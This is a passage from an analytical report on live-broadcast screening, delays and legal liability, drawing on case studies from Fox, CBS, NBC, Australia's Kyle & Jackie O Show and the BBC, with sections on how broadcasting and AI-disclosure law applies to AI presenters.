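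Libel law treats live programmes more leniently. The Defamation Act 1996 gives a broadcaster a defence if it had no effective control over the person who made the statement, took reasonable care, and had no reason to think it was helping to publish a libel. Courts must consider the speaker's previous conduct or character, much as the FCC did with Richie. The defence is mainly useful for guests and callers. A company that had written the speaker's instructions and could switch the speaker off would struggle to use it.

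### When the speaker is a model

An AI presenter on a licensed station is subject to the ordinary broadcasting rules. If Coyotec, Entravision's AI co-host, used the F-word at 8 a.m. on one of the company's American stations, the FCC could pursue the station just as it could if the human co-host had said it. But Section 1464 does not cover internet streams, so a virtual streamer on Twitch is governed mainly by Twitch's own rules. Ruislip Live is also online, and internet radio in Britain does not need an Ofcom licence.

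Under Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act, an organisation that publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that AI produced it. The organisation is exempt if the text has been through "human review or editorial control" and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. This rule has applied since 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 amendment, postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems but not this one.

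The exemption covers only text, so an AI imitation of a real person's voice still needs disclosure even if an editor has approved every word. Article 50 separately requires chatbots to be designed so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious, and human review does not remove that requirement. A company that breaks these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

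The Act does not define "human review". An early December 2025 draft of the European Commission's voluntary code on labelling proposed that publishers record who was responsible, when they approved the text and which version they approved. Such records would make it harder to invent a reviewer afterwards, but they would not show whether the reviewer had read the text, since someone could approve 500 posts in an hour and still have complete records.

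China regulates live streams more directly. Rules from 2016 require streaming platforms to employ enough staff for their size and to have the technical ability to cut off a stream immediately. For news streams, platforms must review the content, including viewers' comments, before it goes out. In this report's terms, the rules require interception for ordinary streams and pre-clearance for news.

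A Chinese code of conduct for online presenters, issued in 2022, also applies to virtual presenters made with AI. Their operators must therefore prevent them from doing anything on the long list of behaviour forbidden to human presenters. Since September 2025, China has also required labels on AI-generated text, sound and video, with no general exemption for material that an editor has checked.

The United States has no equivalent national law, and liability for AI speech depends mostly on older law. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects websites from most claims over what their users post, but it may not protect a company whose own model generated the words. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested this during a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, though remarks at a hearing are not binding.

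OpenAI won the best-known libel case, *Walters v. OpenAI*, in 2025. In answer to a journalist, ChatGPT had produced a false claim that Mark Walters, a radio host, had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia judge ruled that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the answer as fact, partly because OpenAI had warned users about errors. She also found no evidence that the company had been negligent, and noted its efforts to reduce mistakes.

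A company that runs an AI presenter should be careful about relying on this case. One trial court decided it, and the journalist was a single user who had seen the warnings and soon realised that the claim was false. Someone who turns on the radio halfway through a sentence has heard no warning, a point similar to the reasoning in *Pacifica*.

Since January 2026, California has barred companies that developed or used an AI system from defending themselves by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they took proper care or that nobody could have foreseen the harm, so evidence of real review could help them in court.

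### Does the law reward real review?

| Rules | Who is responsible | Does an attempt to prevent harm count? | What review must there be? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US indecency rule | The station | Yes, for the penalty; courts disagree about whether it can be a full defence | None, but the FCC may examine the precautions after a violation |
| Clear Channel settlement, 2004 | The company, with discipline for staff | No exception for staff who tried | A monitor and a long delay for presenters returning from suspension |
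| Ofcom's Code | The broadcaster | A quick apology can help | No fixed method |
| UK libel defence for live programmes | The broadcaster | Yes, if it took reasonable care and had no effective control over the speaker | Whatever reasonable care requires |
| EU AI Act, Article 50(4) | The organisation using the AI | The duty is to disclose, whether or not the text is harmful | Human review or editorial control, which the Act leaves undefined |
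| China's live-streaming rules | The platform and the streamer | The platform must have preventive measures in any case | Review before transmission for news; the ability to cut off other streams |

Under most of the broadcasting rules, having a reviewer makes no legal difference until something goes wrong. The regulator can then examine that failure and judge how good the review was. Fox had a standards representative at the venue and an operator at the delay button, but the FCC found its precautions unreasonable.

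Under the EU exemption, by contrast, a publisher can leave the AI label off an article as soon as it has been reviewed, whether the review was careful or quick. Some publishers want to avoid the label because readers may trust a labelled article less. Unless a regulator investigates, the easiest way to qualify is to have someone approve everything. Editorial responsibility discourages this somewhat, since the publisher still has to answer for a libel, but many errors never lead to a lawsuit.

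It is also unclear how the exemption would apply to live text. An agent that answers questions in a public chat may post within two seconds, which is too fast for anyone to approve each message. Its operator could argue that having a moderator with a mute button counts as "editorial control". If regulators agreed, interception would qualify for the same exemption as pre-clearance, even when the moderator was watching 20 chats at once.

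## Who does the screening, and how many people does it take?

How many chats one moderator watches is a staffing decision. Broadcasters make a similar decision about each live programme, and for many they choose to have nobody listen ahead of the audience. When they do screen a programme, they split the job between several people, some of whom do most of their work before the show begins.

### Before the show

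Standards editors start earliest. For the 2003 Billboard Music Awards, one of the two shows in the Fox case, Fox assigned a standards representative to read the script, attend the dress rehearsals and stay at the venue for the broadcast. According to the FCC, this was Fox's normal practice for live entertainment. An editor can easily change a scripted line before the show, but Nicole Richie's swear words weren't in the script.

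A phone-in has no script, so it relies on a call screener, who answers the phone, asks what the caller wants to talk about and decides who goes on air. The screener can turn away someone who is drunk or abusive, though a caller who wants to cause trouble can get through by being polite to the screener. Screeners also need the authority to refuse people. The Iowa station that the FCC faulted in 1994 suspected its caller but put him on air anyway.

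Outside broadcasts need someone to check the location. Next TV's *Reporting Live. Very Carefully*, from July 2005, describes how local American stations did this after the FCC became stricter. WCVB in Boston sent its news operations manager to choose positions for trucks and reporters, and preferred to build a platform for the camera above the crowd. At a music festival, WSMV in Nashville gave its reporter a wireless microphone and kept the camera operator at a distance, because a camera attracts people who want to be on television. These precautions take one person a few hours and leave fewer incidents to catch later.

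### Who may stop the show

The delay operator listens during the programme. A producer or director can also cut the feed or switch to another camera, and WSMV's director stood by to do so during the festival. A lawyer or policy adviser may be in the room or on the phone.

Other staff also watch for problems, though they have no button to cut the broadcast. At San Francisco's Pride parade in 2005, almost everyone working on KRON's coverage was looking out for shots that might bring a fine, including the reporters, photographers and audio technicians. This probably gave less protection than the number of people suggests, since most of them had another job to do at the same time. KRON also put the parade on a delay and cut four scenes.

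An operator with a seven-second delay has to decide alone, but a longer delay gives somebody more senior time to step in. This happened in July 2025 on an Australian breakfast programme, *The Kyle & Jackie O Show*, when the station dumped a segment in which its star, Kyle Sandilands, was discussing a high-profile court case. Gosby (2025), in *Kyle Sandilands storms off radio show after censor dump*, reports that Sandilands confronted the delay operator, whom the station called the censor. The censor replied that the show's director, Bruno Bouchet, had ordered the dump. Sandilands claimed that lawyers had vetted the segment.

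The legal department of ARN, the company that owns the station, regularly sent staff written instructions not to mention details of current cases. Because the lawyers had set the rule in advance, they didn't have to be listening. The director decided that Sandilands had broken the rule, and the censor pressed the button. The Brag puts the show's delay at 45 seconds, which is long enough for both steps if everyone already knows the rule.

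Stopping speech generally takes less authority than allowing it. Fox's operator could mute Richie without asking anyone, whereas Channel 4 requires two senior executives to approve its most restricted swear word. This makes sense for the broadcaster, because a mistaken mute loses a few seconds of a show, while a mistaken approval can lead to a fine.

The person with the button may still find it hard to use. Sandilands responded to the dump by leaving mid-show, and said he would stay away until the show ran the way he wanted. ARN defended its procedures, but it also called him a passionate broadcaster and hoped he would be back the next day. Censors have a reason to let doubtful material through if they expect a scene like this after every dump, from a presenter worth far more to the station than they are.

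Presenters can't always tell whether the operator has acted. When a guest swore on CBS's *The Early Show* in December 2004, the interviewer, Julie Chen, said on air that she hoped "we had the cue ready on that one". At least one station broadcast the word.

### One operator, ten million viewers

Fox had one operator screening each of the two Billboard awards broadcasts. More than nine million people watched in 2002 and nearly ten million in 2003, according to the FCC, which was defending its ruling against Fox in court.

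Fox told the FCC that the operator had a "Herculean task". He was in effect watching two programmes at once, and had to time each cut in the delayed one while following the live one. Fox was a party to the dispute and had an interest in making the job sound difficult, but the description fits how muting works. The FCC treated it as an admission that the system was inadequate.

After the 2003 show, Fox lengthened the delay and added a second button as a backup on all live broadcasts. By September 2006 it had four buttons for live entertainment, with more than one employee using them, and it recorded some of the riskier performances in advance. It had also bought equipment that timed the cut, so an operator only had to notice the word and press a button. These details come from Fox's own letters to the FCC, which do not give the number of operators. There may not have been one for each button.

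The new equipment may have helped as much as the extra staff, because it removed half of the operator's job. A second operator is useful mainly when the two make different mistakes. If each missed one swear word in ten, and their misses were unrelated, only one in a hundred would get past both. But they hear the same mumbled word over the applause, and each may assume that the other will press the button, so the true figure is probably between one in ten and one in a hundred.

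Two operators who apply the same wrong standard will also make the same mistake every time.

### Two censors on a breakfast show

*The Kyle & Jackie O Show* is the clearest case of a regulator asking for more reviewers and then checking the results. Kyle Sandilands and Jackie "O" Henderson presented it on weekdays from 6 to 10 a.m. on KIIS 106.5 in Sydney, and other ARN stations also carried it. The industry's code forbids content that offends "generally accepted standards of decency", taking into account who the audience is.

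The Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA), which regulates broadcasting, first found a breach of that rule on KIIS in 2020, over comments about the Virgin Mary. It took no formal action because the station had apologised, trained its staff and reviewed its controls. In 2021, Sandilands mocked Paralympic athletes. According to ACMA's *KIIS 1065 Paralympics comments breach decency standards* (2023), the station hired a second censor to assist the first and gave a court-enforceable undertaking to keep the second censor for two years. It also agreed to more training, an independent assessment of its controls and regular reports.

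The station kept its promises, but the breaches continued. ACMA's *Statement of Reasons for Decision to Impose Additional Condition* (2026) lists five more on the Sydney station between June and December 2024, all in the second year of the undertaking, which brought the total since 2020 to eight. Elsewhere ACMA reports nine breaches in its 2025 findings alone, because it counts the Melbourne station's broadcasts separately.

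The censors seem to have been unprepared rather than too slow. In one segment, a quiz called "Tradie vs Lady", the hosts introduced each contestant by name, age, weight and favourite sexual position, and usually added a story about the contestant's sex life. ARN said the quiz had run regularly for more than five years. ACMA's *Investigation report no. BI-703 & 705* (2025) concluded that the sexual references "did not occur accidentally or spontaneously", and that the censors did not appear to have considered the risks of the format in advance. Two other breaches came from games in which the hosts played recordings, made before the show, of colleagues urinating and guessed who they were.

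A delay protects a station against surprises, but these segments were planned. To keep them off the air, a censor would have had to dump a popular feature repeatedly, against the wishes of the people who had designed it, and a third censor would have had the same problem.

It is also possible that the censors heard everything and thought it was acceptable. ARN argued to the regulator that its listeners were mainly broad-minded adults who expected this kind of humour. ACMA replied that 16% of the Sydney breakfast audience and 19% of the Melbourne one were aged 10 to 17, and that a core audience's tastes did not determine what was generally acceptable. If the censors were applying ARN's standard, they may have made few mistakes by it while the regulator kept finding breaches.

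The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) faults the undertaking for requiring the station to hire a censor, train people and write reports, but not to obey the decency rule. The station could therefore break the rule repeatedly without breaking the undertaking. UTS also points out that Australian law puts these duties on the licence holder, which has to control its presenters through their contracts. Sandilands, who was suing the network by then, reportedly claimed that his deal made it fully responsible for everything he said on air. If he was right, he had little contractual reason to make the censors' job easier.

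The station could have learned from complaints what its censors were letting through. But KIIS 106.5 received seven complaints about the show between August and October 2024 and failed to answer six of them within the required 30 business days, according to ACMA's *Enforcement action against Kyle & Jackie O Show licensees for complaint-handling breaches* (2026). ARN's stations have since agreed to an 18-month undertaking about complaints.

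By September 2025 the regulator had stopped treating the problem as a shortage of reviewers. ACMA's *Kyle & Jackie O Show breaches decency rules* (2025) attributes the breaches to "systemic issues" that had persisted despite the additional censors, and describes ARN as apparently "unwilling or unable to rein in these presenters". In March 2026 ACMA imposed conditions on the stations' licences for five years. They ban highly offensive or sexually explicit material from any programme featuring either host, and require an independent audit of the company's systems, contracts, policies and training. ARN's board must then approve a plan to carry out the auditor's recommendations, but the conditions do not require another censor.

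The conditions came too late to be tested on the original show. Henderson had been off air since a disagreement with Sandilands on 20 February, and Sandilands had been absent since 3 March, according to radioinfo's *ACMA imposes new broadcasting rules for Kyle Sandilands and for Jackie O*. The show did not return. AdNews' *ARN revenue slides over ‘brand safety’ and Sandilands payout* (2026) reports that ARN's revenue fell by 14%, to A$127.9 million, in the half year to June. The company linked its loss of market share to "brand safety concerns" about the breakfast show. It agreed to pay Sandilands A$11.6 million in a settlement. Either the lost revenue or the settlement would have paid for many censors, though it is hard to separate the effect of the show's content from that of the presenters' break-up.

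### The staffing sum

Two censors on a show that airs 20 hours a week work a total of 40 hours, only slightly more than one full-time job. A station that broadcasts around the clock airs 168 hours a week, so keeping one censor on duty at all times takes 4.8 people if each works 35 hours (168 ÷ 35).

| What the reviewers cover | Reviewer-hours a week | People needed at 35 hours each |
|---|---|---|
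| A two-hour awards show, with one operator | 2 | Less than 0.1 |
| A breakfast show of 20 hours a week, with two censors | 40 | 1.1 |
| A 24-hour channel, with one reviewer at a time | 168 | 4.8 |
| A 24-hour channel, with two reviewers at a time | 336 | 9.6 |

These figures leave out holidays, illness and breaks. Suppose each person is absent for six weeks a year and, because attention fades, spends 15 minutes of every hour on break. Covering one seat then takes about 7.2 people, and covering two takes about 14.5. A station might manage with fewer if the reviewers had other duties, but then they would not be listening all the time.

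The equipment is cheap by comparison. Next TV reported that LIN TV spent about $200,000 in 2004 on delay equipment for 24 stations, or roughly $8,300 each. The cost per station was about a quarter of the maximum fine for a single indecent broadcast at the time. But an executive at Nexstar, which had 46 stations, said the cost was prohibitive in small markets.

If a reviewer costs $50,000 a year to employ, keeping one seat staffed all week costs $240,000 a year before any allowance for leave, which is more than LIN paid to equip all 24 stations. Staffing one such seat at each station would cost nearly $6 million a year. The National Association of Broadcasters' *Brief for Amici Curiae* (2008) complained about the expense of employing "in-house censors" and said that small and independent stations bore a disproportionate share of it. The association represents broadcasters and was backing Fox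 in the Supreme Court, but these figures support its complaint.

### Why most live hours have no reviewer

Stations limit this burden by delaying only some programs. In 2005, LIN's station in Indianapolis put a five-second delay on its American football pre-game show and on a gala before the Indianapolis 500 motor race. KRON delayed parades and other specials. None of the stations Next TV described delayed its newscasts. According to Next TV, ESPN did not generally delay live sport either, but it made an exception for the Little League World Series, a children's baseball tournament, after a player swore on air.

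A made-up example shows why this is attractive. Suppose a station has ten risky hours a week, each with a 1% chance of a violation, and 158 quiet hours, each with a 0.01% chance. It can expect 0.1 violations a week from the risky hours and about 0.016 from the quiet ones. An operator who covers only the risky hours is on duty for 86% of the expected violations and works less than a third of a normal week. Covering the remaining 14% would take another four and a half people.

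The American networks made a similar choice when they stopped reviewing every episode of established series. Reviewing fewer episodes seems a sensible way to save money when a programme has a long record and few problems.

The method depends on knowing which hours are risky, and broadcasters often learn this from a failure. ESPN added its delay after the player had sworn. A long record can also mislead, as with "Tradie vs Lady", which had run for years before ACMA ruled against it. A station that assumed familiar segments were safe would have ranked it among the least risky.

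News goes out live only partly because of cost. News directors told Next TV that a delay would defeat the purpose of live reporting, and Viacom's head of stations said his stations would stay live even if they were fined for it. As a result, live news has the least protection, even though it is some of the least predictable television. The chief executive of Liberty, which owned 15 stations, said a station could do little about a passer-by making an obscene gesture at the scene of a fire, for example.

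### When there are thousands of channels

A streaming platform has far more live hours than any broadcaster, so each of its reviewers has to cover much more material. In November 2020, China's National Radio and Television Administration required platforms that host live entertainment and shopping to have at least one front-line reviewer for every 50 live rooms (individual channels). Platforms must also regularly report to the authorities how many reviewers and live rooms they have.

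A reviewer who divided an hour equally between 50 rooms would give each one 72 seconds. The real figure could be much lower, because a platform might meet the ratio by counting every reviewer it employs. If its rooms are live day and night, only one reviewer in 4.8 is then on duty at any moment, and that person has 240 rooms and 15 seconds an hour for each. Most rooms are not live all day, which helps, and reviewers presumably use software and viewers' reports to decide where to look. But nobody could listen to 50 people at once, so reviewers working at this ratio can't give each room anything like the attention that Fox's single operator gave to one stage.

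AI channels are harder to staff because they can run through the night. A virtual streamer that talks with its viewers around the clock needs all 4.8 people to keep someone ready with a mute button. It may also have no obvious set of risky hours, since viewers can try to provoke it just as easily at any hour.

Pre-clearance can take much less staff time for speech that does not have to respond to anyone. Suppose the virtual presenters on a station like Ruislip Live talk for five minutes in each hour. That is 14 hours of speech a week, which one person could check in two working days if the system wrote it far enough ahead.

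## Why do words and images get past a delay of a few seconds?

A station with a delay and an operator can still broadcast what it meant to stop. American networks did so on six well-documented occasions between 2002 and 2012. Each time, the network had a delay or believed it had one. The causes varied, and a longer delay would have dealt with only some of them.

### Two years at the Billboard awards

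In December 2002, Cher accepted a career award on Fox. She said that critics had been writing her off for 40 years, then dismissed them with the F-word. Fox told the FCC that its operator, working with a five-second delay, acted too late and instead cut some of what she said afterwards. As a result, the F-word aired and viewers missed speech that didn't need to be cut.

The operator may have missed the word by a wide margin. The FCC examined a tape of the broadcast, and its transcript includes Cher's next sentence, "I still have a job and they don't." If viewers heard all of that sentence, the cut came at least two or three seconds after the word.

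A year later, Paris Hilton and Nicole Richie presented a prize at the same awards, with Fox using the same five-second delay. Richie's script had her mention "pig crap", ask about getting "cow manure" out of a Prada purse, and complain that it was "not so freaking simple". On stage she used the S-word in the first two lines and replaced "freaking" with the F-word. The operator blocked the first S-word, but the other two swear words aired in the eastern half of the country.

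The operator's first press evidently muted the phrase, since the transcript shows only a short gap in the sound, with Richie audible on either side of it. Unlike a dump, a mute doesn't use up the delay, so the delay should still have been at its full length.

Fox said the exchange lasted 22 seconds, and the transcript contains 59 words, counting the two that the operator blocked. If the words were evenly paced, at about 2.7 a second, Richie said the second S-word about six seconds after the first, and the F-word three to four seconds after that.

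| Clock | On stage | On air |
|---|---|---|
| Second 0 | Richie says the S-word | |
| Second 5 | | The operator mutes it |
| Second 6 | She says the S-word again | |
| Second 10 | She says the F-word | |
| Second 11 | | The second S-word goes out |
| Second 15 | | The F-word goes out |

Richie probably paused for laughs, so these times could be wrong by a second or two, but they fit Fox's complaint that the operator was following two programmes at once. Richie swore again about a second after the operator had timed the first mute, and a third time about a second before the second word was due to air.

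The operator could have caught everything by muting the sound for ten seconds, starting at second 5. Fox would have lost a joke about a handbag, but the operator would not have needed precise timing after the first cut. However, an operator is unlikely to silence a celebrity for that long unless somebody has told them beforehand that they may.

There was some warning about seven seconds before the first S-word, when Hilton told Richie on air to "watch the bad language". The FCC took this and Richie's fluent delivery as signs that Richie had planned the remarks.

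Fox removed the offending words from both shows before they aired in the Mountain and Pacific time zones. These edits show that a delay of an hour or more makes it easier to cut a word cleanly, but they are weaker evidence that staff with more time would notice more, because by then the staff knew exactly where the words were.

### Two CBS programmes in 2004

Two months after Richie's appearance, CBS broadcast the Super Bowl halftime show with a five-second delay on the audio but not the video. Justin Timberlake sang that he would have Janet Jackson naked by the end of the song and tore away part of her costume. Nearly 90 million people were watching, according to the Third Circuit's decision in *CBS Corp. v. Federal Communications Commission* (2008).

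The pictures presumably ran five seconds late as well, since otherwise viewers would have seen the singers' lips move long before they heard the words, but CBS had no way to cover them. An operator watching the live stage could have seen the exposure five seconds before it aired, but had a button only for the sound. The exposure lasted just over half a second, so a director who waited to see it on air would have had almost no time to cut to another camera.

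CBS had a script for the show and said it had no advance notice of the stunt. The lyric was already part of a popular song, so someone listening for bad language would have heard nothing unexpected.

It is harder to explain why a swear word aired on CBS's *The Early Show* that December. Julie Chen was interviewing the last four contestants from the reality show *Survivor* live, shortly after 8 a.m., when the runner-up called the winner a "bullshitter". Chen said on air that she hoped the cue was ready, and added, "We can't say that word" and "There is a delay." KDKA in Pittsburgh still broadcast the word.

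CBS did not deny this. It argued with the FCC about whether the interview counted as news, so the FCC did not need to establish what had happened in the control room. The delay may not have been running, or the operator may have missed the word or pressed the button too late. Chen evidently thought the programme was protected, and she had no way to check from her chair. A ready light like the one on the BD600+ would at least have ruled out the first explanation.

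### Two-thirds of a second

At the 2012 Super Bowl, NBC was able to blur the picture, but it did so too late when the rapper M.I.A., a guest in Madonna's halftime show, raised her middle finger to a camera. Sports Video Group's *NBC Missed Blurring M.I.A. Obscene Gesture by ⅔ of a Second* (2012) reports that the network had a five-second delay and that the blur appeared just after the gesture. NBC itself said the blur was two-thirds of a second late. A blur that late would have missed Janet Jackson's exposure completely.

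NBC's spokesman said M.I.A. had made "a spontaneous gesture that our delay system caught late", according to the BBC's *NBC sorry after M.I.A. gesture in Super Bowl half-time*. That could mean two different things.

The operator may have been slow. If the operator took five and two-thirds seconds to notice the gesture, decide to blur the picture and press the button, and the blur took effect immediately, that would explain this result. A six-second delay would then have prevented it.

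Alternatively, the operator may have reacted quickly, but the unit's timing may have been wrong. Suppose that NBC's unit, like the Evertz one, timed the switch itself and allowed one second for the operator to react, but the operator took one and two-thirds seconds. With a five-second delay, the unit would start the blur four seconds after the press, or five and two-thirds seconds after the gesture, which is again two-thirds of a second late. With a ten-second delay, the unit would wait nine seconds instead of four and the blur would be just as late, so the remedy would be a longer allowance for the operator's reaction.

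The National Football League, which had hired the performers and produced the show, blamed NBC's delay. A league spokesman said in ABC News' *M.I.A.'s Middle Finger Was Caused by 'Adrenaline and Nerves'* (2012) that M.I.A. had done nothing similar in rehearsal. This is a weak defence, since a performer planning a surprise would not reveal it in rehearsal. The Parents Television Council, which campaigns against indecency on television, argued that NBC could not claim to have been caught off guard, given the Jackson incident and the performers' careers built on shock.

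Few viewers seem to have noticed the gesture at the time. Sports Video Group reports that TiVo, which makes digital video recorders, saw no significant rise in replays of the moment, and that it became news only when social media users picked it up some minutes later. The halftime audience was 114 million. On a programme with a small audience, a miss this brief could easily leave no record.

### The car chase

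On 28 September 2012, Fox News was showing helicopter footage of a police chase in Arizona. The driver, who had stolen the car at gunpoint, left the road, got out and ran. He then shot himself, and the network broadcast it.

According to Next TV's *Fox News Channel's Shep Smith Apologizes for Accidentally Airing Live Suicide*, the presenter, Shepard Smith, apologised on air and said that the programme had shown the chase live and went to a delay only when the man left the car. He compared this to skipping back five seconds on a home video recorder. Presumably the audience saw the last five seconds again, and everything after that was five seconds late. Skipping back creates the full delay at once, which slowing the programme down can't do. Smith added that the switch to a delay was why he had stopped talking for about ten seconds.

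According to other accounts, there was no delay. Courthouse News reports that Fox usually has a short delay but did not use it this time, and the law firm Osborn Maledon's *Rodriguez v. Fox News Network, L.L.C* (2015) describes the broadcast as airing "without a tape delay". Both accounts concern a lawsuit by the mother of the man's children. The Arizona Daily Star reports that her lawyers said Fox had the technology and failed to use it. The court ruled that the First Amendment protected the broadcast, so the outcome did not depend on whether there had been a delay.

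In WGBH's *Fox News Smith apologizes after man commits suicide on air* (2012), Fox executive Michael Clemente says the helicopter pictures were on a five-second delay and blames "severe human error". Fox's version is probably closer to the truth. Fox had an interest in seeming careful, but Smith gave a specific description on the day, and it reflects poorly on the network because it means the staff had five seconds and did not use them. The versions are also partly compatible, since by Smith's account most of the chase aired without a delay.

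It is less clear what the error was. The producers failed to cut to a commercial in time, and Next TV's *Fox News Accidentally Airs Live Suicide* describes Smith shouting "Get off it!" as the man raised the gun. A delay protects the audience only if somebody watches the undelayed feed, and Smith may have been watching the delayed one. If only the helicopter pictures were delayed, and viewers heard his shout as they saw the gun, then he was reacting to the same pictures they saw, and the five seconds had already passed.

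The staff had more warning than the operators at the awards shows. The man was armed, had fired at the police, and had run some distance from the car before he stopped. But no single moment was as clear a signal as a swear word, and the pictures became more gripping with each second. The most likely explanation is that the people who should have been looking for a reason to cut away were following the story. This is an inference, because Clemente did not say in his statement who made the error.

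The helicopter shot came from KSAZ, the Fox affiliate in Phoenix. According to the lawsuit, KSAZ used a delay to cut away before the death aired (Associated Press, 2014). If so, the warning signs were clear enough for at least one control room with the same pictures to act on them.

The journalism institute Poynter (2012) disputed Clemente's claim that Fox had taken "every precaution". The network could have recorded the chase and shown parts of it once it was over, or not shown it at all. A less drastic precaution would have been a rule to return to the studio whenever an armed suspect left a vehicle. The producer could then have watched for a simple event instead of having to predict what a desperate man would do next.

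The man's two teenage sons saw a clip online a few hours later and learned from it that their father was dead, according to the court opinion quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog.

### A phone in the ballroom

On 21 November 2026, a recording of sex noises began to play during the BBC's live broadcast of the dancing contest *Strictly Come Dancing* from the Tower Ballroom in Blackpool. The judge Motsi Mabuse was giving her opinion of the opening dance. She said, "It's not me," and the noises continued. *BBC apologises for 'any offence caused' by Strictly prank disruption* (Robinson, 2026) reports that the presenter Emma Willis apologised towards the end of the show and that the BBC prepared an edited version for its streaming service.

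Daniel Jarvis, who makes prank videos, said he was responsible. The News International's *‘Strictly Come Dancing’ involves police after bizarre prank on live show* (2026) reports that he is thought to have hidden a mobile phone in the ballroom. Police seized a phone and began investigating.

It is not publicly known whether the programme had a delay. *Tess Daly slips up during Strictly live show*, an article in The Independent about the previous series, explains that the Saturday show is live and that the BBC records the Sunday results show straight afterwards. But American networks also call a show live when it airs a few seconds late. The BBC's apologies did not mention a failed delay, whereas NBC and Fox both quickly mentioned theirs when they had to explain themselves.

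The noises themselves are better evidence. They went on long enough for a judge to comment and for her colleagues to look confused, so an operator with a delay of a few seconds would have clearly heard that something was wrong and could have covered at least the later part. There was probably no delay, though it's possible that there was one and nobody used it.

Jarvis was streaming himself watching the show. He meant the noises for another judge, Craig Revel Horwood, but they played while Mabuse was speaking. A broadcast delay would make such a mistake more likely, but so would the ordinary lag in getting a programme to viewers or the time a call takes to connect.

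The BBC had reason to expect something like this, because Jarvis had also claimed responsibility for playing sex noises during its football programme *Match of the Day* in 2023. Searching the ballroom for hidden phones might have prevented the incident without a broadcast delay, although it would be hard to find one phone in a room full of people carrying their own.

### Would a longer delay have helped?

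| Programme | Delay | Apparent cause | Would a longer delay have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billboard awards, 2002 | 5 seconds | Late press | Yes, if the operator was only slow |
| Billboard awards, 2003 | 5 seconds | Further violations close behind the first | Probably |
| Super Bowl, 2004 | 5 seconds, with no means of covering the pictures | Unprotected channel | No |
| *The Early Show*, 2004 | Length unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
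| Super Bowl, 2012 | 5 seconds | Late press or mistimed blur | Only if the press was late |
| Fox News, 2012 | 5 seconds, according to Fox | Attention on the story | Possibly |
| *Strictly Come Dancing*, 2026 | Probably none | No delay | A short one would probably have been enough |

A longer delay helps most clearly when the operator presses the button late. It would probably have helped with Richie too. With a ten-second delay, the operator would have heard her second S-word about four seconds before the first was due to air, and could have decided to silence the whole passage. But an operator who still tried to remove the words one at a time might have done worse, with as many as three cuts to remember and time correctly. Fox's later equipment timed the cuts automatically, which addressed that problem more directly than a longer delay would have.

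At the 2004 Super Bowl, CBS had a five-second delay but lacked a second button for the picture. With one, an alert operator would have had enough time to blur the picture or switch to a wide shot.

The Fox News case is the hardest to judge. A thirty-second delay might have given somebody time to recover from the shock and press the button. But if everyone in the control room was watching the delayed pictures, they would have seen the gun when the audience did, however long the delay was. For the delay to help, a producer would have had to watch the live feed and ignore the delayed broadcast. That job is dull during a car chase, and people tend to stop paying attention to it.

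These seven cases can't show which cause is most common. They are on record because they led to complaints, lawsuits or headlines, and most involved famous people or very large audiences. An operator who mutes a caller half a second late on a local station at 2 a.m. is probably making the same mistake as NBC's operator, but nobody will ask the station to explain it.

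## Why did the BBC's checks fail in 2025 and 2026?

The BBC had to explain two failures to Parliament. In June 2025, its staff at the Glastonbury music festival noticed offensive speech during a live stream and let the stream continue. In February 2026, its team at the British Academy Film Awards (the BAFTAs) had about two hours before the broadcast and still let a racial slur through.

Most of the public evidence comes from the BBC. Tim Davie, then its director-general, wrote to the House of Commons Culture, Media and Sport Committee about both failures, and the BBC's own Executive Complaints Unit ruled on both. Outsiders have little to check this against. When someone asked Ofcom for its correspondence with the BBC about Glastonbury, Ofcom refused because the law restricts what it can disclose about a business (*Freedom of Information request*, 2026).

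### Seven risky acts and one exception

The BBC assessed every Glastonbury act in advance. On 10 June, 18 days before the set that caused the trouble, senior people from commissioning and editorial policy met to decide how to cover the riskier ones, according to Complete Music Update's *BBC Glasto team had authority to cut Bob Vylan stream says chief* (2025). They put seven acts, including the punk duo Bob Vylan, in "Category A", the highest risk the BBC would accept for a live stream.

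The BBC put the Irish-language rap trio Kneecap in a higher risk category. At the Coachella festival that spring, the group had projected messages against Israel onto screens, and one member faced a terrorism charge, which he denied, for allegedly displaying a Hezbollah flag. The BBC recorded Kneecap's set, had compliance staff review it, and then put it on its streaming service, iPlayer. The uploaded version was largely unedited, according to BBC News' *Kneecap Glastonbury gig 'higher risk' than Bob Vylan, BBC says*.

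Kneecap therefore got pre-clearance, while the other seven acts got interception without a delay. Del Fabbro (2025) reported in *BBC will no longer live stream ‘high risk’ music acts* that the BBC had decided staff could deal with problems as they arose by putting language or content warnings on the screen. Staff could also pull the stream. But without a delay, the audience hears at least the start of the offending words before staff can do either. The emergency switch that radio engineers used in 1921 had the same weakness.

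The people at the 10 June meeting were right that Bob Vylan were risky, but they chose a weak precaution. Del Fabbro describes footage that appears to show the singer at Alexandra Palace in London, about a month before Glastonbury, calling for the death of every Israel Defense Forces (IDF) soldier and saying "Death to the IDF." That concert was probably before the meeting, though it is unclear whether anyone there knew about it. The MP James Frith told Davie that "soft Googling" would have found some obnoxious material, and Davie agreed. The FCC had criticized Fox for a similar failure over Nicole Richie.

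Delaying all seven acts would have been a stricter precaution, but only one seems to have caused a failure on this scale, so the other six delays would have been unnecessary. An unnecessary delay hardly matters if it lasts 30 seconds, but it matters more if the audience has to wait hours for a recording. Davie told MPs that he was giving up some live music with "a slightly heavy heart".

### Two warnings and no cut

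Bob Vylan played on the afternoon of Saturday 28 June. The singer, who performs as Bobby Vylan, led the crowd in chanting "death, death to the IDF". He also gave a speech about a record company boss he had once worked for, in which he abused "Zionists".

According to a BBC statement (2025), staff monitoring the stream escalated several issues during the set and put up warnings twice, but the editorial team decided not to cut the feed.

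The BBC had plenty of people on site. BBC News' *BBC staff at Glastonbury had power to cut Vylan feed* gives Davie's figure of 550. Of these, 328 did production and technical work for BBC Studios, the corporation's production arm, 35 worked for BBC News, and the other 187 included commissioners and compliance staff. Some of the 550 had authority to end the stream "after appropriate consideration". Rupa Huq, an MP and former BBC employee, suggested the BBC had relied on tired and inexperienced people. Davie replied that there were enough senior staff and that those responsible had managed live output for many years.

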